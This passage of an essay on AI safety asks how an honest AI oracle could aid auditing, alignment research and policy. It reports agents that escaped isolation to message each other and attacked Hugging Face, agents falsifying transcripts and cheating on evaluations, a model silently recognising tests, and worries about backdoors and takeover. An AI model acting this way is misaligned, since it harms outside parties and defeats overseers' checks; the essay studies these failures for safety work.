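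The success of plain questioning is encouraging, since most of the models had learned to lie about something specific but often recognised the lie elsewhere. However, the researchers note that they made little effort to build models that would lie consistently, so a more coherent deceiver might score much worse. Most of their detectors also flagged around 5% of ordinary answers. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a day would have 50,000 to review. Some of the flags in the study were correct, and nobody knows what the ideal rate would be.

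The hidden-objective model improved least. Honesty training alone brought it to 36%, and prompting alone to 10%. Some of its confessions were specific, naming the chocolate and its habits of adding population figures for countries and urging people to vote. Asking the original model four times with an honesty prompt produced at least one honest reply about as often as asking the best honest version once, but the auditor then has to recognise which of the four replies are honest.

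It is unclear what the 36% measures. In most of the other test cases, the researchers could show that a false answer was a lie because the model answered correctly without the pressure to lie. They had no equivalent check for whether a model knew its own goals. They point to some evidence that this model was aware of its objective, but they are unsure how well it knew it, and therefore what the highest possible score is. The scoring for this model counted an answer as honest only if it revealed the objective, so a perfectly honest model that did not know its objective would have scored zero.

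### Translating internal activity into text

Auditors who can't count on honest answers can look inside the model. At each step, a language model represents its internal state as activations, which are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

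As Anthropic explains in its public summary, nobody knows what an activation encodes, so the researchers cannot mark a description right or wrong and have to rely on the reconstruction. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The researchers still found that descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked their main case studies with independent methods.

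The method has already helped with a real audit. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put it in a scenario where it could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. The model refused on ethical grounds and never mentioned that this might be a test, but its translated activations described a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that in 10 of 16 evaluations, the translations showed the model recognising a test in more than 5% of cases, though in most of them it almost never said so. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model knew it was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. These agents did better than agents without the tool, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

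Tools like this are becoming more necessary because the newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on translation into text, but in December 2026 Lindsey judged such tools not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Related methods are still improving. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) gave preliminary results in *Circuits Updates* for a better way to read the concepts a model uses in the middle of its reasoning.

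An honest oracle could use these translations as evidence of what another model currently represents in the situations auditors have put it in.

### Would lie detection make alignment ordinary trial and error?

FAR.AI's team argues that reliable lie detection would make alignment close to an ordinary engineering problem, in which people find failures and correct them. They worry about an AI system that becomes misaligned, deceives its developers during testing, and then does serious harm after release, for example by corrupting the training data of its successors. The developers get only one chance, because they discover the fault only after release. A reliable lie detector would let them catch the deception during testing, change the training and try again.

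The team attaches conditions. The tests have to be comprehensive in other respects, and they consider it risky to release an untrusted model with lie detection as the only protection. They also built three small models to show how monitors that see only a model's outputs can fail, and it is worth asking which of these failures an honest oracle would prevent:

- One model judged the safety of transcripts accurately, except that it approved dangerous ones it had written itself. An honest oracle would not do this.
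- Another gave a bad solution to a programming problem and argued for it well enough that a weaker monitor accepted it. Honesty is no help here, because the monitor was mistaken and not lying. The oracle would have to be capable enough to see through the argument.
- A third always used the word "incidentally" when answering physics questions, and denied having any such goal. An honest oracle that saw only a few of its answers might not notice. It would need many physics answers or access to the model's internals. If the model itself became honest, it could simply say so.

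I think FAR.AI's claim holds for faults that a model knows about and that come up in the tests. Developers find many faults of this kind, and being able to trust a model's answers about them would be a large gain. But the standard for "reliable" has to be very high. Suppose nine in ten newly trained versions of a model have a hidden fault, and a detector catches 95% of the faulty versions and passes 95% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 versions, 45 faulty ones and 95 sound ones pass. A laboratory that retrains until a version passes would then have about a one-in-three chance of releasing a faulty model. An honest, calibrated oracle would report that chance instead of a simple pass, provided it knew how common the faults were.

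A model may be unable to predict what it will do in conditions it has never encountered. Its forecast can be honest but wrong, and a lie detector would not catch the error. A separate oracle may forecast the model's behaviour better than the model can, but it also needs evidence about similar conditions, and there may be very little such evidence for systems far more capable than any that exist.

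### The Hugging Face break-in

A break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows which questions would have helped. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the break-in from about 1,300 transcripts. METR evaluates AI systems. Its two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but on July 8 some of them, mostly ones with impossible tasks, found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually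 joined in and posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the proof without breaking in. They did not use it, because they believed the grader would read their transcripts and reject it, but OpenAI had built no such check. To find out how the grader worked, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find records of other runs. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, partly to help their peers.

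Suppose OpenAI had been able to question an honest oracle, or honest versions of the agents, a week earlier. Some natural questions would probably have revealed nothing:

- *"Do you have a secret goal?"* METR's account doesn't suggest that the agents started out with one. They wanted to pass their tasks, which is what OpenAI had asked of them, so an honest agent could have said no.
- *"Would you attack another company?"* An agent asked this on its own, with no message board and an ordinary task, might sincerely have said no. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Nothing suggests that they could have foreseen this.
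- *"Will these agents break into Hugging Face next week?"* Even a very good oracle might have given a low probability. The attack depended on an agent finding working credentials on the internet, and on a false belief about the grader. Someone would also have had to think of Hugging Face.

More modest questions would have done better:

- *"How many of these tasks are impossible?"* This is a question about software, and the answer would have shown that thousands of persistent agents were about to get tasks with no legitimate solution.
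- *"Can the agents communicate with each other in any way?"* An oracle with a description of the network could have pointed to the package store. OpenAI says that a model had gained administrator access to it on June 26, almost two weeks before the first message.
- *"What do these agents do when they can't solve a task?"* OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. An oracle that had read those records would have had good evidence. One without them would have had to guess.
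- *"If we run this experiment as planned, how likely is it that agents gain access to any computer they are not supposed to use?"* This covers the break-in without naming its target, and a capable oracle with the records could well have given a high number.

It might have been most useful to ask the agents while they worked, "Are you doing anything outside your assigned task?" They knew they were, so an honest agent would have said yes without having to predict anything. The first message appeared on the evening of July 8 and the attack began early on July 11, so there would have been more than two days to stop it.

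METR's own investigation had to rely on AI systems that might not be honest. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that these agents had lied to them. An honest oracle would remove this worry, but not the other problems that METR describes. The analysis agents missed large amounts of data, reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified parts of the record, in what seem to have been small tests. An honest oracle that trusted those parts would have repeated the falsehoods, believing them to be true.

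### Finding a fault and repairing it

A laboratory that knows what its agents did still has to work out how to prevent the behaviour. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or how to correct it, but METR wants future investigations to do so. According to The Decoder, METR's proposed questions include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably deal with the cause. An honest oracle could be very useful for the last question, because a laboratory could describe each countermeasure and ask how likely it is to work before working on it for months.

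Some obvious repairs would have fixed only the part of the problem that investigators could see. Closing the package store would have shut down the main message board, but agents had started another board five hours earlier, and some exchanged files through outside services. Removing the impossible tasks from ExploitGym would have removed the main reason to cheat there, but agents would have had the same reason to cheat in the next set of tasks that included impossible ones. One researcher suggested to METR that the agents cooperated so readily because OpenAI had trained them to work with other agents in certain situations. If that is right, the training that makes agents useful in teams also helped cause the attack, and OpenAI would need a way to keep them useful in teams without making such attacks more likely. Someone would have to invent that method before an audit could test it.

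## Speeding up alignment research

Alignment research includes inventing ways to keep agents useful in teams without making them join attacks. An honest oracle would speed up this kind of work, but how much depends on which parts it shortens.

### The steps of a research project

Suppose a team needs 100 days for a project. It spends 15 days finding a problem worth solving, 15 proposing ideas, 20 predicting which ideas will work, 40 running experiments and 10 checking the results. (These figures are invented.) An oracle takes no actions, so it can't run the experiments, but suppose it makes everything else 20 times faster. The other 60 days shrink to 3, the experiments still take 40, and the project takes 43 days. In general, if a fraction $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

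$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

which is about 2.3 for $p = 0.6$ and $s = 20$. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Even an oracle that did its 60% of the work instantly would only raise the factor to 2.5.

The team can ask the oracle to rank the problems that people describe to it. Questions about regret can also reveal problems that nobody has described. OpenAI might have learned this way that impossible tasks were a more urgent problem than secret goals.

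The team can also extract ideas from the oracle as text, one bit at a time, but ideas are already plentiful. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a team of AI agents to do alignment research. In early trials, they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Many of these sounded principled but did not work.

An honest oracle would probably help most by predicting which ideas will work. Suppose one idea in ten works and each takes four days to test. The team then needs ten experiments on average, which take the 40 days assumed earlier. If half the ideas the oracle picks work, the team needs only two experiments on average. Those take 8 days and the whole project takes 11, about nine times faster than before. The formula misses this gain because it treats the amount of experimental work as fixed. According to Wen and colleagues, researchers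 often ask how well a direction would turn out if they spent a given amount of computing time on it, and they currently need expensive work to find out. The team would also learn quickly whether the oracle is good at such forecasts, since every experiment tests one. However, the results of some training runs may be impossible to predict without doing the training, in which case an honest oracle would give nearly every idea the same 10% chance of working.

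The oracle can help researchers choose experiments, though it can't run them. Bengio and colleagues argue that researchers can turn probabilistic predictions into experimental designs without using an agent trained to pursue goals. A standard method is to pick the experiment expected to reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose two explanations for a model's lies are equally likely. An experiment with a 90% chance of a positive result under one explanation and 10% under the other yields about 0.53 bits of information on average, out of the 1 bit needed to identify the right explanation with certainty. If the chances are 60% and 50%, the experiment yields about 0.007 bits and is hardly worth running. Ordinary code can do this calculation from the oracle's probabilities.

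When the results are in, the oracle can estimate the chance that a good one came from a bug, a lucky random seed or leaked test answers. This saves time only if the team accepts the estimate. If the team repeats every check by hand, the original project takes 52.5 days instead of 43.

### Asking for the solution

A laboratory might skip these steps and ask the oracle for a method of aligning AI systems that are far more capable than people. It could then ask how likely the method is to work.

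Using an untrustworthy system for alignment research would be reckless. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI systems doing AI research might plant backdoors in the code they write, to help future versions escape human control. An honest oracle would not do that, nor would it praise a weak method to please researchers. If it knows a solution and the question describes what would count as one, it will give the laboratory that solution.

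But the oracle may not know an alignment method that would work on a system far more capable than people. Nobody has trained such a system, so the existing data may fit both methods that would keep working on it and methods that would fail. More reasoning can't always make up for missing evidence. The oracle might answer that the best method it can find has a 30% chance of working. That answer would still be very useful, because it would give the laboratory a strong reason not to build the system yet. The laboratory could also ask which experiments would be most informative about the 70% chance of failure.

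People may also be unable to state what they need. An experiment on software bugs shows how much this can matter. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that researchers gave the model Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, which are places where a program breaks a rule it should follow. The model found 8 of the bugs when it had to infer the rule and then argue informally that the code was correct. It found all 21 with the same method when the researchers supplied the rule. For the other 13 bugs, the model could apparently do the reasoning but lacked the rule it needed to check.

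Nobody can supply the corresponding rule for alignment. An oracle can interpret a vague request sensibly, but people may have chosen the wrong property. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one reader recalled that aircraft in the 1980s and 90s flew into terrain while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers had measured reliability in many ways, but researchers from outside the field had to introduce ideas such as "mode confusion", where pilots misunderstand what the automation is doing.

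Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AI research agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if none of them is trying to sabotage the work. This could happen because alignment research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and are hard to supervise. Honesty removes only part of this problem, because an honest oracle can still be wrong about a fuzzy question, but it would report its doubts. Suppose an argument for a method's safety has 50 steps, and each has an independent 99% chance of being right. People who check the steps one at a time may find them all convincing, but the chance that every step is right is only about 60%. A calibrated oracle would give that figure if asked about the whole argument.

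If the oracle's answer is a complete training program, a laboratory could run it even if its staff don't understand it. But in practice they would have to adapt it to new hardware, data and customers, and people who don't understand why a method works can't tell which changes will break it. They could ask the oracle about every change they noticed, but they might make some without noticing.

### Asking what researchers would have written

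A less direct way to get research from a predictor is to ask it what researchers would write, as in Wei Dai's winning contest entry. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) develops this approach at length. It treats a language model as a predictor of what someone would observe in the world, and looks for conditions under which the most likely observation is good alignment research.

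This suits a system that only continues text, because it may not give its best answer to a direct question. If the text before the gap looks like an internet forum, the system is likely to continue it with a typical forum reply, whereas it may write something better after what looks like the first page of an excellent report.

With an honest oracle, the laboratory would describe a situation, such as "these 50 researchers work on alignment for ten years with ample funding and then write a report", and ask for the probability that the report's first bit is 0. Ordinary code would choose 0 with that probability, add the chosen bit to the context, query the oracle about the next bit, and repeat until the report was complete. This method is attractive because nobody has to define a solution in advance. The oracle only predicts what the researchers would write, and the imagined researchers decide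 what counts as success.

The approach can fail because of who the author turns out to be. Suppose that AI systems write 5% of all the reports in the predicted future. One in ten of their reports solves alignment, compared with one in 10,000 of the reports by people. If the laboratory asks for a report that solves alignment, the probability that an AI wrote it is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.1}{0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.0001} \approx 98\%$$

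If that AI is misaligned, its report may contain a deliberate flaw, and an honest oracle would predict the flaw too. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this as one of the main dangers, and suggest describing situations where very capable AI is unlikely and asking only for work that people could plausibly produce. That has become harder since 2023 because AI agents already do some alignment research, so a forecast of next year's papers is partly a forecast of what AI systems will write.

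Ruling out AI causes a different problem. If the context states that it is 2045 and advanced AI still doesn't exist, a good predictor will infer a cause, such as a war, and will predict the work of researchers who lived through it. The laboratory can avoid this by asking what would happen if someone sealed the team off from AI today and left everything else unchanged.

The predicted team can also be wrong, even after ten years of work. And predicting its report in detail may take about as much thinking as doing the research. An oracle without enough computing power would spread its probability over a huge number of possible reports. The code would then pick one, complete with tables of results from experiments that nobody has run. The report would read like finished work, but its tables, like one run of a weather simulation, would show only one of many outcomes the oracle considers possible.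 This wouldn't be dishonest, but a careless reader could mistake the report for a discovery.

An honest oracle has an advantage over a text predictor here, because the laboratory can follow up by asking it whether the main claim in a predicted report is true. Predicted reports are therefore best used as a source of ideas, which the laboratory then asks the oracle about directly.

### A machine that proves theorems

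Mathematics is the field where people can most easily trust an answer they can't follow. In Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a dialogue by Yudkowsky, Alice proposes a sealed AI that searches for proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. A simple program checks each proof, and only its one-bit verdict leaves the box. Bob agrees that this might be safe but considers it useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world.

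Bob's argument draws on the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. When its researchers knew exactly which theorem they wanted to prove, they usually also knew whether it was true. Most of their work was thinking up the theorems. Bob says that if they had always had the box, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be "maybe a week or a month ahead".

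Alice's question stopped being hypothetical in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it within a day, using several independent checkers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the mathematician James Maynard as saying that no human yet fully understands it.

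Bob's doubts about the value of such a proof are fairly well founded. The Riemann hypothesis describes how the prime numbers are distributed, and no known plan for aligning AI depends on it. The proof matters more to safety as evidence of what AI can do. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Yudkowsky called the problem "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The article leaves open whether the same ability extends far beyond mathematics and code.

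The proof also shows when people can rely on reasoning they don't understand. Mathematicians had agreed on a short statement of the hypothesis long before anyone proved it, and independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the statement in Mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. People could therefore rely on the result however long and strange the rest of Claude's proof was. Alignment has no agreed statement to check a proof against.

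But Bob's estimate of a week or a month may be too low for a modern system. His box can only judge theorems that people bring to it. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude's agents proved about 30,300 theorems while putting the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. The agents worked largely without supervision, so they evidently handled many of the intermediate steps themselves. In the dialogue, Alice also suggests letting the box propose theorems, and Bob objects that it might hide a trick in them that lets it take over. An honest oracle would not do that. It could suggest definitions and theorems about AI systems and estimate how well each describes a real neural network, which no proof checker can do. That would help much more than the box, though nobody knows how much of alignment such theorems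 could cover.

### Proofs about software

Software verification is closer to safety than number theory is. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points and show that, for inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment, the programs exit normally without a crash or memory error.

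Such proofs make it harder for attackers to steal a model and for an agent to break out of the computer it runs on. But they cover only one kind of weakness. A proof that a library can't crash doesn't stop an agent from logging in with a password it found online, or from leaving messages for other agents in a shared package store. Metz also points out in *Cyber Defence* (2026) that someone must first write a specification of how an application should behave. This is fairly easy for "does not crash", because a crash means the same thing in any program.

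Cryptographic proofs can also help people oversee AI. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that proves that a specific language model produced a given reply. An outside evaluator could use it to confirm that the model a company serves is the one the evaluator tested. In Anthropic's trials, the system took about 72 times as much GPU capacity as ordinary use. The developers also warn that their paper, their formal proofs and the code that runs may not match exactly. The proof shows only which model produced the reply, so a verified reply can still be a lie.

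### The case for automating the researchers

According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once AI can improve itself. Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, made a careful case for doing so in two essays from 2025. His *AI for AI safety* calls for using advanced AI labour especially to make progress on safety, improve estimates of risk, and strengthen the ability to hold back when a system is too dangerous to build.

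The argument rests on two feedback loops. In one, capable AI helps to build more capable AI. In the other, people use AI safely to get better at handling more capable AI. In Carlsmith's worst scenarios, the capabilities loop runs at full speed while safety still depends on people, who are slow and few.

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sets an intermediate target, the "alignment MVP" (for minimum viable product, a term from Jan Leike). This is AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Carlsmith reasons that building one can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, and may be much easier. Three things could prevent success:

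- The AI might scheme, by sabotaging research or by withholding good work it could have done.
- People might be unable to tell good research from bad.
- Developers might not spend enough time, money, computing power and staff on it.

An honest oracle would remove the danger of sabotage. It would also largely solve the problem of withheld work, provided people ask for it. It would do little about limits on time and money, which its owner controls.

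An honest oracle's effect on evaluating research depends on the kind of research. In "number-go-up" work, people only have to check whether a score improved. In "normal science", they can use experiments or mathematical proof. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting how a much smarter system would behave, they can do little more than think about the question, and Carlsmith notes that people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way. AI assistance may not solve this problem. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that it would let average crowd workers judge new research in string theory. An honest oracle would help them, because they could ask it whether a paper is right and believe the answer, but they would learn only what the oracle thinks. If its judgement on conceptual questions is poor, it will give them a probability close to 50%.

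Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to improve methods for judging other alignment research. Even if this doesn't find a solution, it could provide evidence that the danger is real.

### Results from AI-run alignment research

Wen and colleagues tested how well AI could do the measurable part of this work. They chose a problem that stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves: a weak model labels examples, and a stronger model has to learn from the labels without copying the mistakes. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

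$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{score with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have with all correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents, which shared findings on a forum, reached 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

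This is a striking result for a task with an automatic score, but it did not transfer easily. When the researchers applied another of the agents' successful ideas to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production system, the improvement was within the noise. They suspect the signals they drew from the model were not good enough. The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, an agent could learn the correct answer to a test question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose.

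In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner moved on to ten actual alignment failures, including deception and flattery. According to Anthropic's summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect score, depending on the failure, without a loss of general ability on the tests used. The methods also worked on benchmarks that the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

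For deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, while methods from six experienced researchers closed 20%. The comparison favors Claude because it made more than 150 attempts in one run, while the researchers had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

In the test most relevant to the future, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours improving a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks, and some failures are too rare or too new to have a benchmark. A monitor found cheating attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts.

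These agents already do much of what the oracle did in the 100-day project, and they also run the experiments. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. By Amdahl's law, making the agents faster will soon matter less than designing worthwhile evaluations for them.

An honest oracle could score models in a way the agents can't. A laboratory could give it a newly trained model's records and ask, "How likely is this model to deceive its developers about something important in the next year?" The answer would be a score for exactly what people care about, and agents could try to improve that score. But, as with a guardrail, agents that make thousands of attempts will find the cases the oracle misjudges. A careful laboratory would show the agents the oracle's scores on some questions and keep other questions, and other kinds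 of evidence, for a final check.

### Whether capabilities would speed up as much

The same oracle could tell a laboratory which training changes would make its next model more capable. Bengio and colleagues intend the Scientist AI partly for this purpose, as a safer alternative to agents.

Capabilities research may well gain more from an honest oracle than alignment research does. Much of it aims to raise a measurable number, so people can state precisely what they want and check whether they got it. It also depends heavily on expensive experiments, and good predictions would let a laboratory skip most of the ones that would fail. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a reader argues that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. Developers can ultimately judge capabilities by revenue and can recover from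 a failed attempt, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgement and some failures would be permanent. Automation of capabilities work is already under way. One item on a critic's list, discussed in Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, is that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.

Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that capabilities researchers also have results that are hard to evaluate, and that companies will pay to solve this problem for commercial reasons. An honest oracle would make this less reassuring, because it would help alignment and capabilities researchers overcome the problem at the same time.

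Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally would not be enough. If it would take four years to build a dangerously capable system and six to learn how to align it, an oracle that made both kinds of research 2.3 times faster would cut those times to about 1.7 and 2.6 years. The gap would shrink from two years to less than one, but the system would still come first. For the alignment method to be ready in time, alignment research would have to speed up by at least 1.5 times as much as capabilities research.

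A laboratory could try to achieve this by asking only about alignment. An honest oracle wouldn't volunteer advice on capabilities, so the restriction would work better than it would with a team of researchers who discuss everything. However, many answers help with both alignment and capabilities. A method that stops agents from faking test results makes them safer but also better at programming, and the laboratory would probably use that extra ability to build its next model.

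## Informing governments and agreements between rivals

Slowing capabilities research would also give alignment research time to finish first. A laboratory can slow only its own work, so slowing its competitors too would take a government or an agreement between developers. Many people would welcome a slowdown. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. But governments disagree about how close and how large the danger is, and rivals can have reasons to keep going even when they agree about the danger.

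### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

Informed people's forecasts from 2026 differ widely. In November, the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

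The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey in April and May. Participants forecast when most of the panel would agree that AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, who have unusually accurate forecasting records, gave 2047.

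Much of this gap concerns facts. The panel answered before METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and that investigation influenced Lifland and colleagues more than any other single factor. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues attribute a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. The panel also underestimated the pace of progress on a question that could be checked against measurements. Its experts expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

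People who have read the same evidence still disagree. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Lifland and colleagues' methods give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. An honest oracle could weigh these methods and give a probability for each year, but it would need the evidence. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. If an oracle had only the public version, its answer would have to reflect uncertainty about those bottlenecks. If Anthropic let an oracle read the full version, a government could get a better estimate without seeing the analysis.

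Forecasts of harm differ even more. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert puts this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and at 1%, 5% and 10% if it progresses rapidly. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who helped introduce ELK, thinks that building AI as fast as possible would create about a 50% chance of an AI takeover. Some of the difference may come from the questions, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. An oracle could answer both questions under the same assumptions. It could also address the panel's disagreement about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules in time.

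Suppose the oracle puts the risk of catastrophe from AI at 3% and everyone believes it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that "even a 1% chance of something going really, really bad is not acceptable". A health minister who expects AI to cure cancer sooner might accept 3%. The oracle can estimate how many patients would die during a two-year delay and how much the delay would reduce that risk. But people have to decide how much future generations count, and whether a company may impose a risk on people who never agreed to it.

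### How well AI systems forecast now

Governments can already buy forecasts from AI systems. The British government has used the forecasting company Mantic, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. On ordinary questions about world events, the best of these systems now match the best people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on September 5, 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament with hundreds of entrants. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), written by a forecaster who has worked with one of the AI companies, explains that parity here means the two were statistically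 indistinguishable.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals were ahead by 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to show a real difference. In the second quarter of 2025 they had been ahead by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

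A government choosing a policy needs conditional forecasts, such as how likely a cyberattack is with and without a new law. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts expected them to improve gradually but thought they were still worse than top superforecasters. The government also needs to know what the law would cause, which is harder to forecast than what tends to happen in countries that pass such laws.

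The tournaments also provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2050. Most of their questions resolve within months, and accuracy falls as the horizon gets longer. In a 2015 study cited by Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as well as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. Nobody has a comparable record over decades, or for a catastrophe that has never happened. An honest oracle would report its uncertainty about such questions, and its range might still be wide enough to include both 2% and 10%.

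### A game between two developers

The difference between 2% and 10% can change what developers should do. Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or race. If both pause, each gets 6. If one races alone, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 5. But if anyone races, there is a probability $p$ of a catastrophe that replaces these payoffs with a loss of 90 for each developer. (The payoffs are invented.) A developer that races alone can then expect

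$$10(1-p) - 90p = 10 - 100p$$

and the other outcomes follow in the same way:

| What a developer does | What its rival does | Payoff at $p$ = 2% | Payoff at $p$ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Pauses | 8.0 | 0 |
| Pauses | Races | −1.8 | −9 |
| Races | Races | 3.1 | −4.5 |

At 2%, each developer does better by racing, whether or not the other races, although both would prefer that both pause. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Bengio describes the current race. At 10%, a developer does better by pausing if its rival pauses. If the rival races, the developer still does better by racing, because it faces the risk of catastrophe either way and racing gives it a chance at the prize.

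The switch happens at $p$ = 4%, where racing alone pays exactly 6. Above that, the decision depends on how likely the rival is to pause. Pausing is better if that probability is greater than

$$\frac{5-5p}{1+95p}$$

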